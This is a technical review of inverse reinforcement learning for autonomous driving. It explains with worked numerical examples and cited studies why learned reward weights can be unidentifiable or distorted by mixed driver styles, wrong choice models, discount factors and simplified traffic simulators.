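That result requires a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic outcomes, connected states, the right model of the driver and successful training. Traffic violates several of these conditions. Jerk and steering effort usually depend on the action, and the outcome of a merge depends on other drivers. The states can also fail to be connected. If a car travels at a fixed speed and the state includes its distance along the road, every possible next state is the same distance further on. The overlaps then connect different lanes but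 not different distances, so g may include any function of distance. This is harmless while the speed is fixed, but a planner that could slow down might linger wherever g happened to be high.

More flexible rewards often fit better, as in Google Maps, though they did not in the Waymo test. With more flexibility, more rewards also fit the same data. A reward with four weights can have at most four undetermined numbers, while an unrestricted reward in a traffic model with 64 million states can have 64 million. A flexible reward is reasonable for predicting what drivers do on familiar roads. For a car that has to drive somewhere new, or a reviewer who wants to read the weights, a short list of features with one or two learned ones seems safer.

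### One reward for two kinds of driver

Good features don't help if the demonstrations come from drivers who want different things. Suppose drivers can follow the car ahead at a gap of one, two or three seconds, and the only feature is that gap in seconds. Cautious drivers give it a weight of +2 and assertive drivers −2.

| Drivers | One second | Two seconds | Three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
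| Assertive | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Half of each | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
| One reward fitted to both | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The average gap in the mixed data is two seconds, and a weight of zero reproduces it. The fitted driver therefore has no preference about the gap, although every driver in the data has a strong one. If 70% of the drivers are cautious, the weight becomes 0.53, which looks like one driver with a mild preference for long gaps.

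Adding the square of the gap as a second feature makes the model match the mixed percentages exactly. The two-second gap then has a reward about 1.3 points lower than both other gaps. This reward describes a nonexistent driver who likes tailgating and hanging back equally and dislikes anything in between.

The simplest remedy is to sort drivers into groups, perhaps by average gap and acceleration, and fit one reward to each group. A latent-style model does the sorting and fitting together. It assumes K styles, each with its own reward and share of the drivers. The program starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each driver belongs to each style, refits each reward with the drivers weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. In the example, a driver with one recording at three seconds is 98% likely to be cautious, while one recording at two seconds leaves the odds even.

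Such models need several choices from each driver. With one choice per driver, the mixed percentages give only two independent numbers, but the model has three unknowns: two weights and the share of cautious drivers. For example, weights of 2.2 and −1.83 with 48% cautious drivers give the same percentages as the true values. Repeated choices by the same driver would separate these explanations, but a drone or roadside camera may record each car for less than a minute. The engineer also has to choose K, and a larger K never fits the training data worse.

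### A 2026 thesis on mixed demonstrations

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, points out a practical gap in these models: they return several rewards without indicating which one the car should use. His alternative fits a single reward but lets the designer choose the style. IQ-Learn, the method he builds on, learns the value Q of each action and works out the reward from it as r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Koev adds a penalty for differences between this reward and a multiple of a target,

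cos α × (own progress) + sin α × (effect on neighbours).

At α = 0° only the car's own progress counts, and at 90° only its effect on others.

Koev tested this in a simulated junction without traffic lights. The demonstrations came in equal parts from three synthetic experts he had trained with α set to 0° (egoistic), 45° (prosocial) and 90° (altruistic).

| Policy | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Speed (km/h) |
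|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert | 29% | 70% | 1% | 28 |
| Prosocial expert | 25% | 54% | 21% | 16 |
| Altruistic expert | 29% | 0% | 71% | 5.8 |
| IQ-Learn on the mixture | 18.0% | 23.6% | 58.4% | 10.2 |
| With egoistic target | 29% | 55% | 16% | 20 |
| With prosocial target | 23% | 46% | 32% | 16 |
| With altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% | 3.8 |

Without a target, the car did not drive like any of the experts. Koev classes its behaviour as closest to prosocial, but the car arrived less than half as often as the prosocial expert. In a smaller grid test, it stopped before the junction and never crossed. The targets changed the driving in the intended direction, although the altruistic car mostly avoided collisions by standing still.

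Koev also argues that the prosocial car learned safer driving from the whole mixture, because it collided less often than the prosocial expert (23% against 25%). That difference is about as large as the variation between runs, and the car also completed fewer crossings. A bigger limitation is that the target uses the same two scores that trained the experts, and Koev acknowledges that nobody has such scores for real drivers. The designer chooses the style, so the method is better evidence about how to steer a car than about what a mixed group of drivers wants.

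### A wrong model of how drivers choose

Even with data from one driver and the right features, an algorithm can infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong model of how the driver makes decisions. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied the three most common models. The first assumes that the driver always takes an optimal action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the action's value if the driver acts optimally afterwards and β measures how consistent the driver is. The third is maximum causal entropy.

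All three also need a discount factor, which engineers often pick by habit. Suppose a driver approaching an exit can move over early and lose 1 point now because of slow trucks, or move over late and brake hard in ten seconds. The driver does each half the time, so the two must be equally bad after discounting, and the braking penalty is 1/γ¹⁰, where γ is the discount factor per second. The penalty is 2.87 with γ = 0.9 and 1.11 with γ = 0.99, and both fit the driver's choices perfectly.

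Suppose that the next exit is three seconds away and slower trucks raise the cost of moving early to 1.5. If the driver's real discount factor is 0.9, braking late costs 2.87 × 0.9³ = 2.09, so the driver moves early. A car that used a discount factor of 0.99 for learning and uses it for planning calculates that cost as 1.07, so it brakes hard at the exit.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards at distance 0 rank all policies the same way, rewards at 0.5 are practically unrelated, and rewards at 1 rank policies in opposite ways. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result for the discount factor contradicts what they presumed in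 2022, that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies.

Shaping explains how a tiny error can matter so much. Suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.9 and the algorithm assumes 0.901. The algorithm cannot detect shaping calculated with 0.901, so it may return a reward that includes a potential of 1,000 for the left lane. At the driver's discount factor of 0.9, the bonuses no longer cancel, which leaves 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 extra point for every second in the left lane. This is ten times the original difference between that lane and the position behind the trucks.

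This is a worst case, and limiting the size of the weights would exclude it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still includes the true reward. With a few sensible features, the error is more likely to resemble the one at the exit.

They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward. A driver who chooses the left lane 50.1% of the time and one who chooses it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, but it takes about a million independent choices to distinguish either driver from an indifferent one.

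Real drivers depart from all three models in known ways. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people are often sensitive to risk and that they discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over the next few moments and much less over later ones. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of choice caused large errors in the inferred reward but a more accurate model reduced them, which is more encouraging than the worst case.

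It is hard to learn both the reward and a model of how the driver makes choices. A driver who tailgates, for example, may enjoy it or may misjudge distances. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that choosing the simplest joint explanation of behavior doesn't reliably separate a person's goals from their mistakes.

### Errors that leave the best policy unchanged

Some false assumptions are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that if the driver is Boltzmann-rational but the engineer assumes the wrong β, the learned reward still ranks every policy correctly. The same is true if the engineer assumes the wrong noise level in the maximum causal entropy model.

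Assuming Boltzmann rationality also leads to the correct best policy under a much broader range of errors, as long as the driver takes the best actions more often than the others in every situation. Suppose a driver behind a truck overtakes gently half the time, stays 30% of the time and overtakes abruptly 20% of the time. If overtaking gently is best, the learned reward will rank it first. It may still rank the other two wrongly, since the driver might stay behind the truck out of habit.

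Maximum causal entropy, which is closer to what most driving studies use, doesn't have this protection. Suppose a driver can turn left, which leads to two equally good routes, or right, which leads to one. The driver turns left 55% of the time because the left routes are slightly better, and uses each of them equally often. If all three routes were equally good, the model would predict that two thirds of trips go left. Only 55% do, so it assigns the right route a reward 0.49 points higher than either left route.

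The reassuring result for Boltzmann rationality also assumes unlimited data, correct discounting and transition probabilities, and a reward flexible enough to reproduce how often the driver takes each action. A reward built from a short feature list may not be that flexible. For example, the driver on the slip road merges into 73% of short gaps beside calm neighbours, so merging is the best and most common action there. But a car following the reward that omits the neighbour still waits.

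## How simplified bird's-eye simulations distort learned rewards

A wrong model of traffic can distort a learned reward as badly as a wrong model of the driver. IRL uses the traffic model, usually a simplified bird's-eye simulation, to evaluate the manoeuvres the driver didn't make, so errors in the model affect the learned reward weights.

### Two meanings of "bird's-eye"

"Bird's-eye" can describe a planning program's input. The car's sensors locate nearby road users, software draws them on a map from above, and the planner works from the drawing. In *Scaling Planning for Automated Driving using Simplistic Synthetic Data*, Stoll, Mazzola and colleagues (2023) used a grid of 256 × 256 cells, each 25 centimetres wide, with 13 yes-or-no layers for things like lane boundaries, speed limits, the route and the recent positions of other vehicles. In *Urban Driver*, Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues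 (2021) instead used a list of map elements and tracked objects. Both planners drove real cars, so a top-down input can support capable driving. It does lose information, since Stoll's 13 layers don't include brake lights or indicators.

"Bird's-eye" also describes a simulated traffic world in which vehicles are rectangles on a flat map. In the simulator behind *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the world's entire state consists of boxes for the road users, lines for the map and the colours of the traffic lights. *Pictura* (2026) points out that simulated drivers in such worlds usually act on exact information that hardly any on-board sensor could supply.

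The distortions come mainly from the simplified world rather than the bird's-eye view. Real traffic drawn from above still includes people who make room, hesitate or do something odd, but a simulation lacks these behaviors unless its programmers add them.

Where the human drove also matters. In the 2004 experiment, the human drove in the simulator, so the algorithm's crude traffic model matched the traffic the driver faced. The learned weights could at best describe someone playing with a simulator in which crashes had no consequences. Most later studies record people on real roads and use a simulation to explain their driving, so the simulation can differ from the conditions they drove in.

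### How the traffic model gets into the weights

Maximum entropy IRL fits the reward weights so that the predicted features match those measured from real driving. The predictions also depend on the traffic model, so the fitted weights compensate for any errors in that model.

Suppose that drivers on a slip road merge into a certain kind of gap 70% of the time and otherwise wait. Waiting scores 0. The engineer assumes that the time saved by merging is worth 2 units and wants to infer C, the cost of a collision. If a merge ends in a collision with probability p, merging scores 2 − pC, and the model predicts

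P(merge) = exp(2 − pC) / (1 + exp(2 − pC)).

This equals 0.7 when 2 − pC = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so pC must be 1.153. The driving determines only the product pC, and p comes from the simulation.

| Other cars in the simulation | Simulated risk p | Inferred cost C | Merges where the true risk is 0.001 | Merges where the true risk is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave as on the road | 0.001 | 1,153 | 70% | 0.007% |
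| Never make room | 0.1 | 11.5 | 88% | 87% |
| Always make room | 0.0001 | 11,527 | 0.007% | 0% |

The last two columns assume that the finished car uses the true crash risk. In the second row, the simulated traffic does not react to the merging car, so one merge in ten ends in a crash. The recorded drivers merged anyway, and the only way to explain their choice in this simulation is that they hardly mind crashing. The inferred crash penalty is therefore a hundred times too low, although the drivers behaved the same way in every row. All three penalties fit the recordings equally well, so the error cannot be detected from the likelihood.

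If the car plans with the same faulty simulation, the error in the simulated risk cancels the error in the learned collision penalty. With a risk of 0.1 and a penalty of 11.5, the car again merges 70% of the time. But it uses the same penalty for other decisions, and the simulation may be accurate for some of them. The risk of braking late behind a queue depends more on the car's own brakes than on whether other drivers yield, so even a simple simulation may get it right. If that risk is 0.01, the human treats late braking as a loss of 11.5 units, while the car treats it as a loss of 0.115 and brakes late to save a moment.

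Setting the collision penalty C by hand shifts the error to the value of time. With C fixed at 1,153 and a simulated collision risk of 0.1, merging loses 115 units on average, so the learned reward has to value the time saved at 116 units instead of 2. A car using this reward would take excessive risks to save time.

Counting real crashes doesn't help much, because they are rare. If 500 recorded merges include no collision, the engineer can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.006, and so that the collision penalty is above about 190. The count sets no upper limit on the penalty, since the risk could be far smaller. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, so a few hours of drone footage are unlikely to contain even one. Also, p is the risk as the driver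 judges it, so even a perfect simulation would give the wrong penalty for a driver who underestimates the danger.

### Good reasons that turn into tastes

Other simplifications affect the reward in a similar way. When a driver does something for a reason that is missing from the simulation, the algorithm has to attribute the behavior to the features it has.

| In the simulation | What the driver did on the road | What the weights may record |
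|---|---|---|
| Positions are exact | Refused a 25-metre gap that might really have been 15 metres | A dislike of 25-metre gaps |
| Nothing is hidden | Slowed beside a parked van in case a child stepped out | A liking for low speed |
| Cars change lanes without jolts | Put up with the normal jolts of a lane change | Indifference to jerk |
| There are no cyclists | Moved left to give a cyclist room | A preference for the left of the lane |
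| Other cars follow a script | Crept forward to show an intention to go | A liking for standing close to the junction |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h over the 50 metres around a parked van adds 2.4 seconds to the trip. In a simulation that leaves out children who might be hidden behind the van, there is no reason for the delay. If the learned reward favours low speeds as a result, the car will also drive needlessly slowly on an open road. If the engineer adds a feature for parked vans, the car will slow down for vans but not for a hedge that blocks just as much of the view.

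The jerk row follows from the gradient. If simulated lane changes are smoother than real ones, real drivers produce more jerk than the model predicts, so the gradient raises the jerk weight, which becomes less negative and can turn positive.

### When the driver and the car see different things

Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) tested in *IGDrivSim* what happens when a program imitates drivers whose view differs from its own. They call this difference an imitation gap. In their example, a car that copies people recorded in clear weather will drive too fast in fog, because nobody in the recordings needed to slow down.

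Grislain and colleagues' benchmark uses Waymax, a simulator that reproduces urban scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They trained four learners on 152,808 scenes and tested them on 44,097. The first learner had access to everything in the recording, the second only to what was within six metres, and the third only to what was within four. The fourth had a constant error in its own position, drawn at random with a standard deviation of three metres. They trained each learner by behavioural cloning, then trained it again with an added penalty for every time step spent in a collision or off the road.

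| Learner's view | Scenes with a collision: cloning | With penalty | Scenes off the road: cloning | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.20% | 21.18% | 8.18% | 6.87% |
| Position error | 22.39% | 20.91% | 8.95% | 7.20% |
| Six metres | 23.61% | 22.97% | 6.03% | 5.01% |
| Four metres | 24.42% | 24.45% | 7.31% | 4.16% |

The penalty reduced the four-metre learner's off-road rate by 43%, but slightly increased its average distance from the human's path, from 4.12 to 4.20 metres. One would expect this if a car that can see only a short distance has to drive in a way that no human demonstrated. Grislain and colleagues saw the learner brake hard when a road edge came into view, where people had braked early and gently.

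The overall evidence for the gap is weaker. The penalty also helped the learner that had the full recording. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to remaining differences between recorded data and what a human perceives, such as the lack of sound. Under cloning alone, both short-sighted learners left the road less often than the one with the full view. The four-metre learner's collision rate didn't improve, and each figure averages only two training runs.

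The experiment concerns imitation, not IRL. In principle, IRL should cope better with fog, because a planner with the right reward and a model of its own poor visibility would slow down. But to infer that reward, the engineer has to model what the human could see. In a bird's-eye simulation, the error is usually the reverse of the one in the experiment, because the simulated driver can see behind the parked van when the real driver couldn't.

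### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest way to make simulated traffic look real is to replay a recording, as in the DriveIRL tests. The speeds, gaps and lane changes then all come from human drivers, but the traffic does not react to the car being tested.

Scheel and colleagues trained their planner in a simulator of this kind, using 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto. They note that the simulation is a good approximation only while the car stays fairly close to the recorded car's path. In tests on 3,600 scenes of 25 seconds, their planner had 15 front, 46 side and 101 rear collisions per 1,000 miles. Some of the rear collisions might not happen on a road, where the car behind can brake, but Scheel and colleagues don't say how many. The planner's behaviour also affects the number of rear collisions, because plain behavioural cloning had 997 per 1,000 miles in the same test.

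Replay makes manoeuvres that the driver rejected look more dangerous than they would have been, as Huang and colleagues suggested for Highway 101. This can also hide the driver's motive. If the driver could have merged a second earlier but waited out of politeness, the algorithm will treat the wait as crash avoidance.

Replay also makes courtesy impossible to measure. Suppose a courtesy feature measures how much speed other cars lose because of a manoeuvre. Replayed cars never respond, so the feature has the same value for every candidate, and the data can't determine its weight. Huang and colleagues found that replayed traffic raised test error slightly, but test error measures only how closely the model matched the human's driving, so the effect on the weights could be larger.

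*Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues, 2025) directly compared replayed and reactive traffic. The researchers used drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits, cut into 5,750 ten-second snippets. Open-loop training taught a network to copy one recorded step at a time. In closed-loop training, the network drove for the whole snippet and learned from the consequences of its errors. The researchers ran the closed-loop training twice, first with the network driving every vehicle and then with it driving a single vehicle among replayed ones. In the test, the network always drove every vehicle, about 26 per scene.

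| Training | Vehicles that collided | Time off the road | Distance from human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (IDM and MOBIL formulas) | 0.80% | 0.00% | 5.31 m |
| Open-loop | 2.67% | 6.42% | 2.22 m |
| Closed-loop, network drives all | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m |
| Closed-loop, others replayed | 0.65% | 1.59% | 1.16 m |
| Closed-loop with collision penalty, network drives all | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m |
| Closed-loop with collision penalty, others replayed | 1.28% | 2.23% | 1.59 m |

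The closed-loop rows use the best combination of methods, a reward for staying close to the human's path and a trained discriminator. Open-loop training did worse than closed-loop training with either kind of traffic. In the last two rows, which are the most relevant to reward learning, the same collision penalty produced 7.5 times as many collisions when the network had learned among replayed cars. IRL infers penalties from driving, so if the driving that results from a penalty depends on the simulated traffic, the penalty inferred from a given way of driving will too.

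The pattern wasn't uniform across versions: without the discriminator, the penalty led to a collision rate of 0.39% with both kinds of traffic. In that version, the network trained among replayed cars also stayed closer to the human, at 1.83 metres compared with 3.57 for the other network, although the 3.57 figure varied greatly between runs. Bitzer and colleagues didn't infer a human reward in any of these experiments.

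Compared with the best learned model, the formulas in the first row produced a number of lane changes slightly closer to the human pattern, but accelerations about 20 times further from it on the same kind of scale. An engineer who checked only lane changes would wrongly conclude that the scripted traffic was realistic.

### Traffic that learns to react

Learned agents are networks trained on recordings to drive the other vehicles and respond to the learner. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) trained such agents by adversarial IRL, so IRL helped to create the realistic traffic it needs. They used 38,255 trajectories from the public INTERACTION dataset and 88,540 from a dataset by the company DeepScenario. Drones recorded both datasets above merges, roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights.

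On the DeepScenario data, 0.38% of the simulated vehicles collided with another vehicle, compared with 14.71% for a version trained by behavioural cloning. After ten seconds, the simulated road users were on average 7.09 metres from their real counterparts' positions, compared with 7.75 metres for cloning. The reactions clearly reduced collisions, though the final positions were only slightly more accurate.

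However, the reward behind these agents reflects more than drivers' preferences. The discriminator usually recognises simulated driving, so the learner's average reward is negative, and it can increase its total reward by crashing to end a run early. In earlier work, Konstantinidis and colleagues added 5 to the reward at every step to prevent this. Their new method adjusts the added amount after every round of training to keep the average reward at a chosen target.

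The researchers tried targets from 1 to 39 and chose 9 for the DeepScenario data and 33 for INTERACTION. At five steps per second and with their discount factor of 0.95, a vehicle that crashes at the start of a ten-second run loses about 166 units of future reward with a target of 9 and about 609, or 3.7 times as much, with a target of 33. This difference comes from the researchers' choice of targets, so it isn't evidence that the INTERACTION drivers fear crashes more than the DeepScenario drivers.

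Konstantinidis and colleagues replaced the fixed bonus of 5 in their older model with the adjustable one. On INTERACTION, collisions fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, while the distance from the human's final position rose from 8.51 to 9.05 metres. The recordings were the same, so the extra caution came from the bonus. This is sensible for building simulated traffic, but the resulting reward reflects the bonus as well as how people drive.

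The agents also became less accurate in unfamiliar places. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained agents on the DeepScenario data, which is mostly from Germany, and tested them on INTERACTION, which also covers China and the United States. Their final distance was 12.62 metres, compared with 8.34 metres for agents trained on INTERACTION itself. The collision rate rose only from 0.38% to 0.51%. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) warn that learned rewards may not transfer to other road layouts or traffic densities.

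Above all, learned agents lack experience of unusual behaviour. The recordings show how people respond to ordinary drivers, but IRL also requires estimates of how they would have responded to manoeuvres that drivers rarely or never choose. Rahmani and colleagues note that agents trained by imitation can match the recorded statistics and still respond implausibly when something in the scene changes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues report that even in normal scenes, the best entries in a 2024 competition for realistic traffic agents had collision rates of about 4%. If the simulated merges had a collision risk of 4%, the inferred collision penalty would be about 29 instead of 1,153.

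### Traffic that learns from itself

In self-play, copies of one program drive all the vehicles and improve together by trial and error, so training needs no recordings of how people react. The designers write the reward themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded their agents for reaching a destination and penalized them for collisions and for leaving the road. They took the starting positions and destinations from 10,000 scenes in the Waymo dataset and trained for 24 hours on one graphics processor. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of the agents reached their destination, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. They estimate that this is still roughly one crash every ten kilometres.

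These agents adapt to each other rather than to people. If all copies learn to make room for merging cars, merging has almost no risk in the simulation, and an engineer who uses these agents to explain human merges will get the cost of 11,527 in the third row of the merge table. A car using that cost would almost never merge among real drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) argues more generally that agents trained only to maximise a reward may become unpredictable to people and unable to coordinate with them safely.

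Researchers have therefore started using human data again. *SPACeR* uses a large model of human driving to reward agents for behaving like people, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data. This should make the agents' conventions more human. However, *TerraZero* (2026) objects to one such method because it ties behaviour to the recorded demonstrations, which contain few reactions to unusual manoeuvres.

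### How well simple simulators can work

The best argument for simplified simulations is that planners trained in them can drive well. Stoll and colleagues generated about 3,000 sequences within hours on an ordinary computer using highway-env, a small open-source simulator in which the IDM formula controlled both the traffic and the expert. A network trained on these sequences by behavior cloning drove a test car through roundabouts and along country roads near Renningen in Germany. Without a separate safety module, it completed more than 90% of drives in light traffic and about 90% when the researchers staged encounters with other cars.

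They also trained the same network on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving. In their random roundabout test, the network trained on simulated data succeeded 95% of the time and the one trained on nuScenes never succeeded. The test favored the first network because it took place in the simulator that had generated that network's training data, so the drives in the real car are better evidence.

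Those drives also revealed problems that had not appeared in simulation. The car reacted to vehicles in a nearby car park and had trouble with vehicles of unusual size, because the training data contained neither. Stoll and colleagues added parked cars and random vehicle sizes. They also flipped random cells of the input grid to imitate sensor noise, which made no measurable difference in the clean simulation but made the plans steadier on recorded data. A search based on simulated performance had suggested that a grid four times coarser would be enough, but the finer grid gave a more comfortable ride. The researchers conclude that a simple simulator is good enough if developers regularly compare it with real driving and extend it.

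In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a simple simulator, Gigaflow, on a much larger scale. It generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and their agents drove 1.6 billion km in it. The resulting policy, trained without any human data, achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. They also report that the policy looks realistic compared with human driving and averages 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

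*TerraZero* notes that Gigaflow used only synthetic maps and gave all its agents the same vehicle dynamics, which makes the results more impressive. The incident figure calls for some caution because the other cars in that test were copies of the same policy. Results this good may also be hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) follows the same broad approach with open-source software, and its models did not match Gigaflow's performance. Even so, a world of boxes and lines is not too simple to teach good driving.

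### Why a good driver doesn't confirm an inferred reward

None of these planners inferred a reward from human driving. Stoll's network copied a formula, and Gigaflow used a hand-written reward. Their simulators needed enough variety for a policy to learn to cope with the road. IRL uses a simulator to infer why people drove as they did on one particular road, so the simulator has to be accurate for that road, and more variety won't make up for errors.

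Designers often randomise the simulated world so that the policy learns to handle varied conditions, but this can distort the inferred reward. Suppose an engineer doesn't know how readily people make room and therefore varies the merging risk between 0.0001 and 0.1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. A policy trained this way would probably be robust. But the average risk is 0.0145, so if the simulated drivers know only the average, the inferred collision cost is 1.153/0.0145, or about 80. The real drivers faced a risk of 0.001 and had a collision cost of 1,153. More simulated driving won't bring the estimate closer to 1,153, because 80 is the correct value for the randomised world.

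Good or human-like driving doesn't identify a reward either, as the DriveIRL example showed. In the merge example, a car that never merges into a gap with a 1% risk could have a collision cost of 1,153 or 11,527. Gigaflow's policy looked realistic even though its designers chose its reward. They may have guessed the human reward roughly right, but realistic driving alone can't confirm that.

A simplified simulation distorts some reward weights more than others. The weights for avoiding jolts on an empty road and keeping to the middle of the lane depend mostly on the car's own motion, so a decent vehicle model is enough to learn them. The weights for collisions, gaps and courtesy depend heavily on how other people react. An engineer can find out which weights are affected by fitting the reward to the same recordings several times, switching between replayed, scripted and learned traffic. If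 the collision penalty jumps from 11.5 to 1,153 when only the simulated traffic changes, it can't yet be treated as a measure of how strongly the driver wants to avoid collisions. A weight that stays the same is more believable, unless all the simulations share the same mistake.

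## Evidence that narrows the set of possible rewards

Refitting a reward with different simulated traffic can show that a weight is unreliable, but it adds no information about the driver. To learn more about the driver, an engineer has to watch people drive in conditions where the competing rewards predict different choices.

### One more road

The driver's choice on each road gives a set of inequalities, and the driver's true weights must satisfy the inequalities from every road. In ordinary traffic, the driver chose policy B, which spends half the time in the right lane and never collides. With the collision weight set to −1, that choice allowed any right-lane weight w₁ from −1 to 0.2. When the right lane is empty, the driver can also choose policy C, which keeps right all the time without collisions. If the driver chooses C over B, then 0.5w₁ ≥ 0, so the range shrinks to between 0 and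 0.2, which rules out a dislike of the right lane. If the driver stays with B, the range shrinks to between −1 and 0, which rules out a liking for it.

Observing the driver in light traffic can narrow the range again. Suppose that keeping right in light traffic means spending 5% of the time in collision (like the earlier figures, this one is unrealistic). Preferring this to B requires 0.5w₁ − 0.05 ≥ 0, so the driver's decision shows whether w₁ is above or below 0.1.

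A different vehicle helps in the same way. In the earlier example, each lane change added 0.2 to the jerk total, so the data fixed only the combined penalty of 0.1 per lane change. Suppose the same driver moves to a smoother car, where a lane change adds 0.05, and now behaves as if each one costs 0.07. If a is the penalty for a lane change and b the penalty for a unit of jerk, then

a + 0.2b = 0.1 and a + 0.05b = 0.07,

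which gives a = 0.06 and b = 0.2. More recordings of the old car would only have repeated the first equation.

### Roads chosen by the learner

Amin and Singh prove that, when the learner chooses the environments, a logarithmic number of experiments removes all ambiguity except scale, additive constants and the case of an indifferent driver. This requires that the learner can set any transition probabilities and sees the driver's complete optimal policy each time. If the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is within logarithmic factors of the best possible selection.

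*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who carries one lasting reward θ from task to task, where each task adds a known reward R of its own. In parallel parking, R might reward getting into the space, while θ covers courtesy, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. The paper gives a very short proof that two lasting rewards lead to the same behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. The scale of θ is no longer ambiguous, because R comes in known units. For example, if a driver needs a bonus of 0.3 to put up with a situation, the size of that bonus shows how strongly the driver dislikes it.

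In the proof, the driver in each state s can either stay there forever or move permanently to a reference state worth zero. The driver stays if θ(s) plus the bonus R(s) is positive and leaves if the sum is negative. If θ(s) lies between −1 and 1, a demonstration with a bonus of zero reveals its sign. A second demonstration, with a bonus of −0.5 if θ(s) is positive or 0.5 if it is negative, halves the range again. After seven demonstrations, the range is 0.016 wide. Each demonstration tests every state at once, so the number needed doesn't grow with the number of states.

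This result relies on the strong assumptions that the driver never makes a mistake and that the engineer can rebuild the road at will. In practice, nobody can make a driver stay beside a cyclist forever, for example. The reward must also depend only on the current state. If it can also depend on the next state, shaping bonuses cancel on every road, so observing the driver on different roads cannot reveal them.

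When the learner can't choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes instead. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate weights and drives according to the weights at its centre. If the car's policy falls short by more than ε, the person demonstrates a better one. The demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm encloses the other half in a new, smaller one. With d features, the number of mistakes is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), regardless of the number of states. For four features, each mistake removes at least 9.5% of the volume. The algorithm may never find the reward. For example, if every trip uses the same road, the car drives well after one correction and learns nothing more.

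### Two drivers with one reward

These results assume a driver who always takes the best action. For a maximum entropy driver, one policy leaves the value function V free, but a second policy that comes from the same reward restricts it. With a noise level of one,

r = log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁T₁V₁ = log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂T₂V₂,

where T₁ and T₂ average over the next states in each environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. Their condition was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test on a table of numbers.

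The table has one row for every combination of state and action, and one column for every unknown value in V₁ and V₂. In the two-state truck example, γ = 0.9 and every attempt to pull out succeeds on the first road. On the second road, only one in five attempts succeeds, and a failed attempt leaves the car behind the trucks.

| State and action | V₁, trucks | V₁, left lane | V₂, trucks | V₂, left lane |
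|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the trucks: pull out | 1 | −0.9 | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Behind the trucks: stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Left lane: stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Left lane: drop back | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The rank of the table is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With two experts and n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. Here the last row is ten times the third minus nine times the second, and the other three are independent, so the rank is 3, as required for two states. If the two roads were identical, the rank would be 2. With three experts, the required rank is 3n − 1.

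In the earlier example, two drivers both pulled out 90% of the time, but for different reasons. On the second road, one pulls out 90% of the time and the other about 65%, so their behavior there distinguishes them.

The test assumes unlimited data. If the second road's success rate were 95% instead of 20%, the rank would still be 3, but the two rewards would predict 90.0% and 89.6%. Telling these predictions apart would take more than 20,000 recorded choices. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in estimated transition probabilities.

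The experts can also share a road and differ only in their discount factors. The two-state example also passes the test in this case. But the engineer has to know both discount factors, which are usually guesses in driving studies.

A linear reward is easier to identify because there are fewer possible rewards, though it needs a larger table, with one extra column per feature. The behavior of two experts can determine the reward exactly unless some weighted sum of the features is constant, as with lane indicators that add up to 1. In that case, it can determine the reward only up to an additive constant.

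If part of the state changes independently of what the driver does, as the weather does, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward. A driver may like or dislike rain in itself, but the amount of rain is the same under every policy, so this preference never affects a decision. The same problem arises in simulations that replay recorded traffic, because the other cars move the same way whatever the simulated car does. A reward for how fast other people travel therefore cannot be identified there, although it would matter on a road where the car can make them brake.

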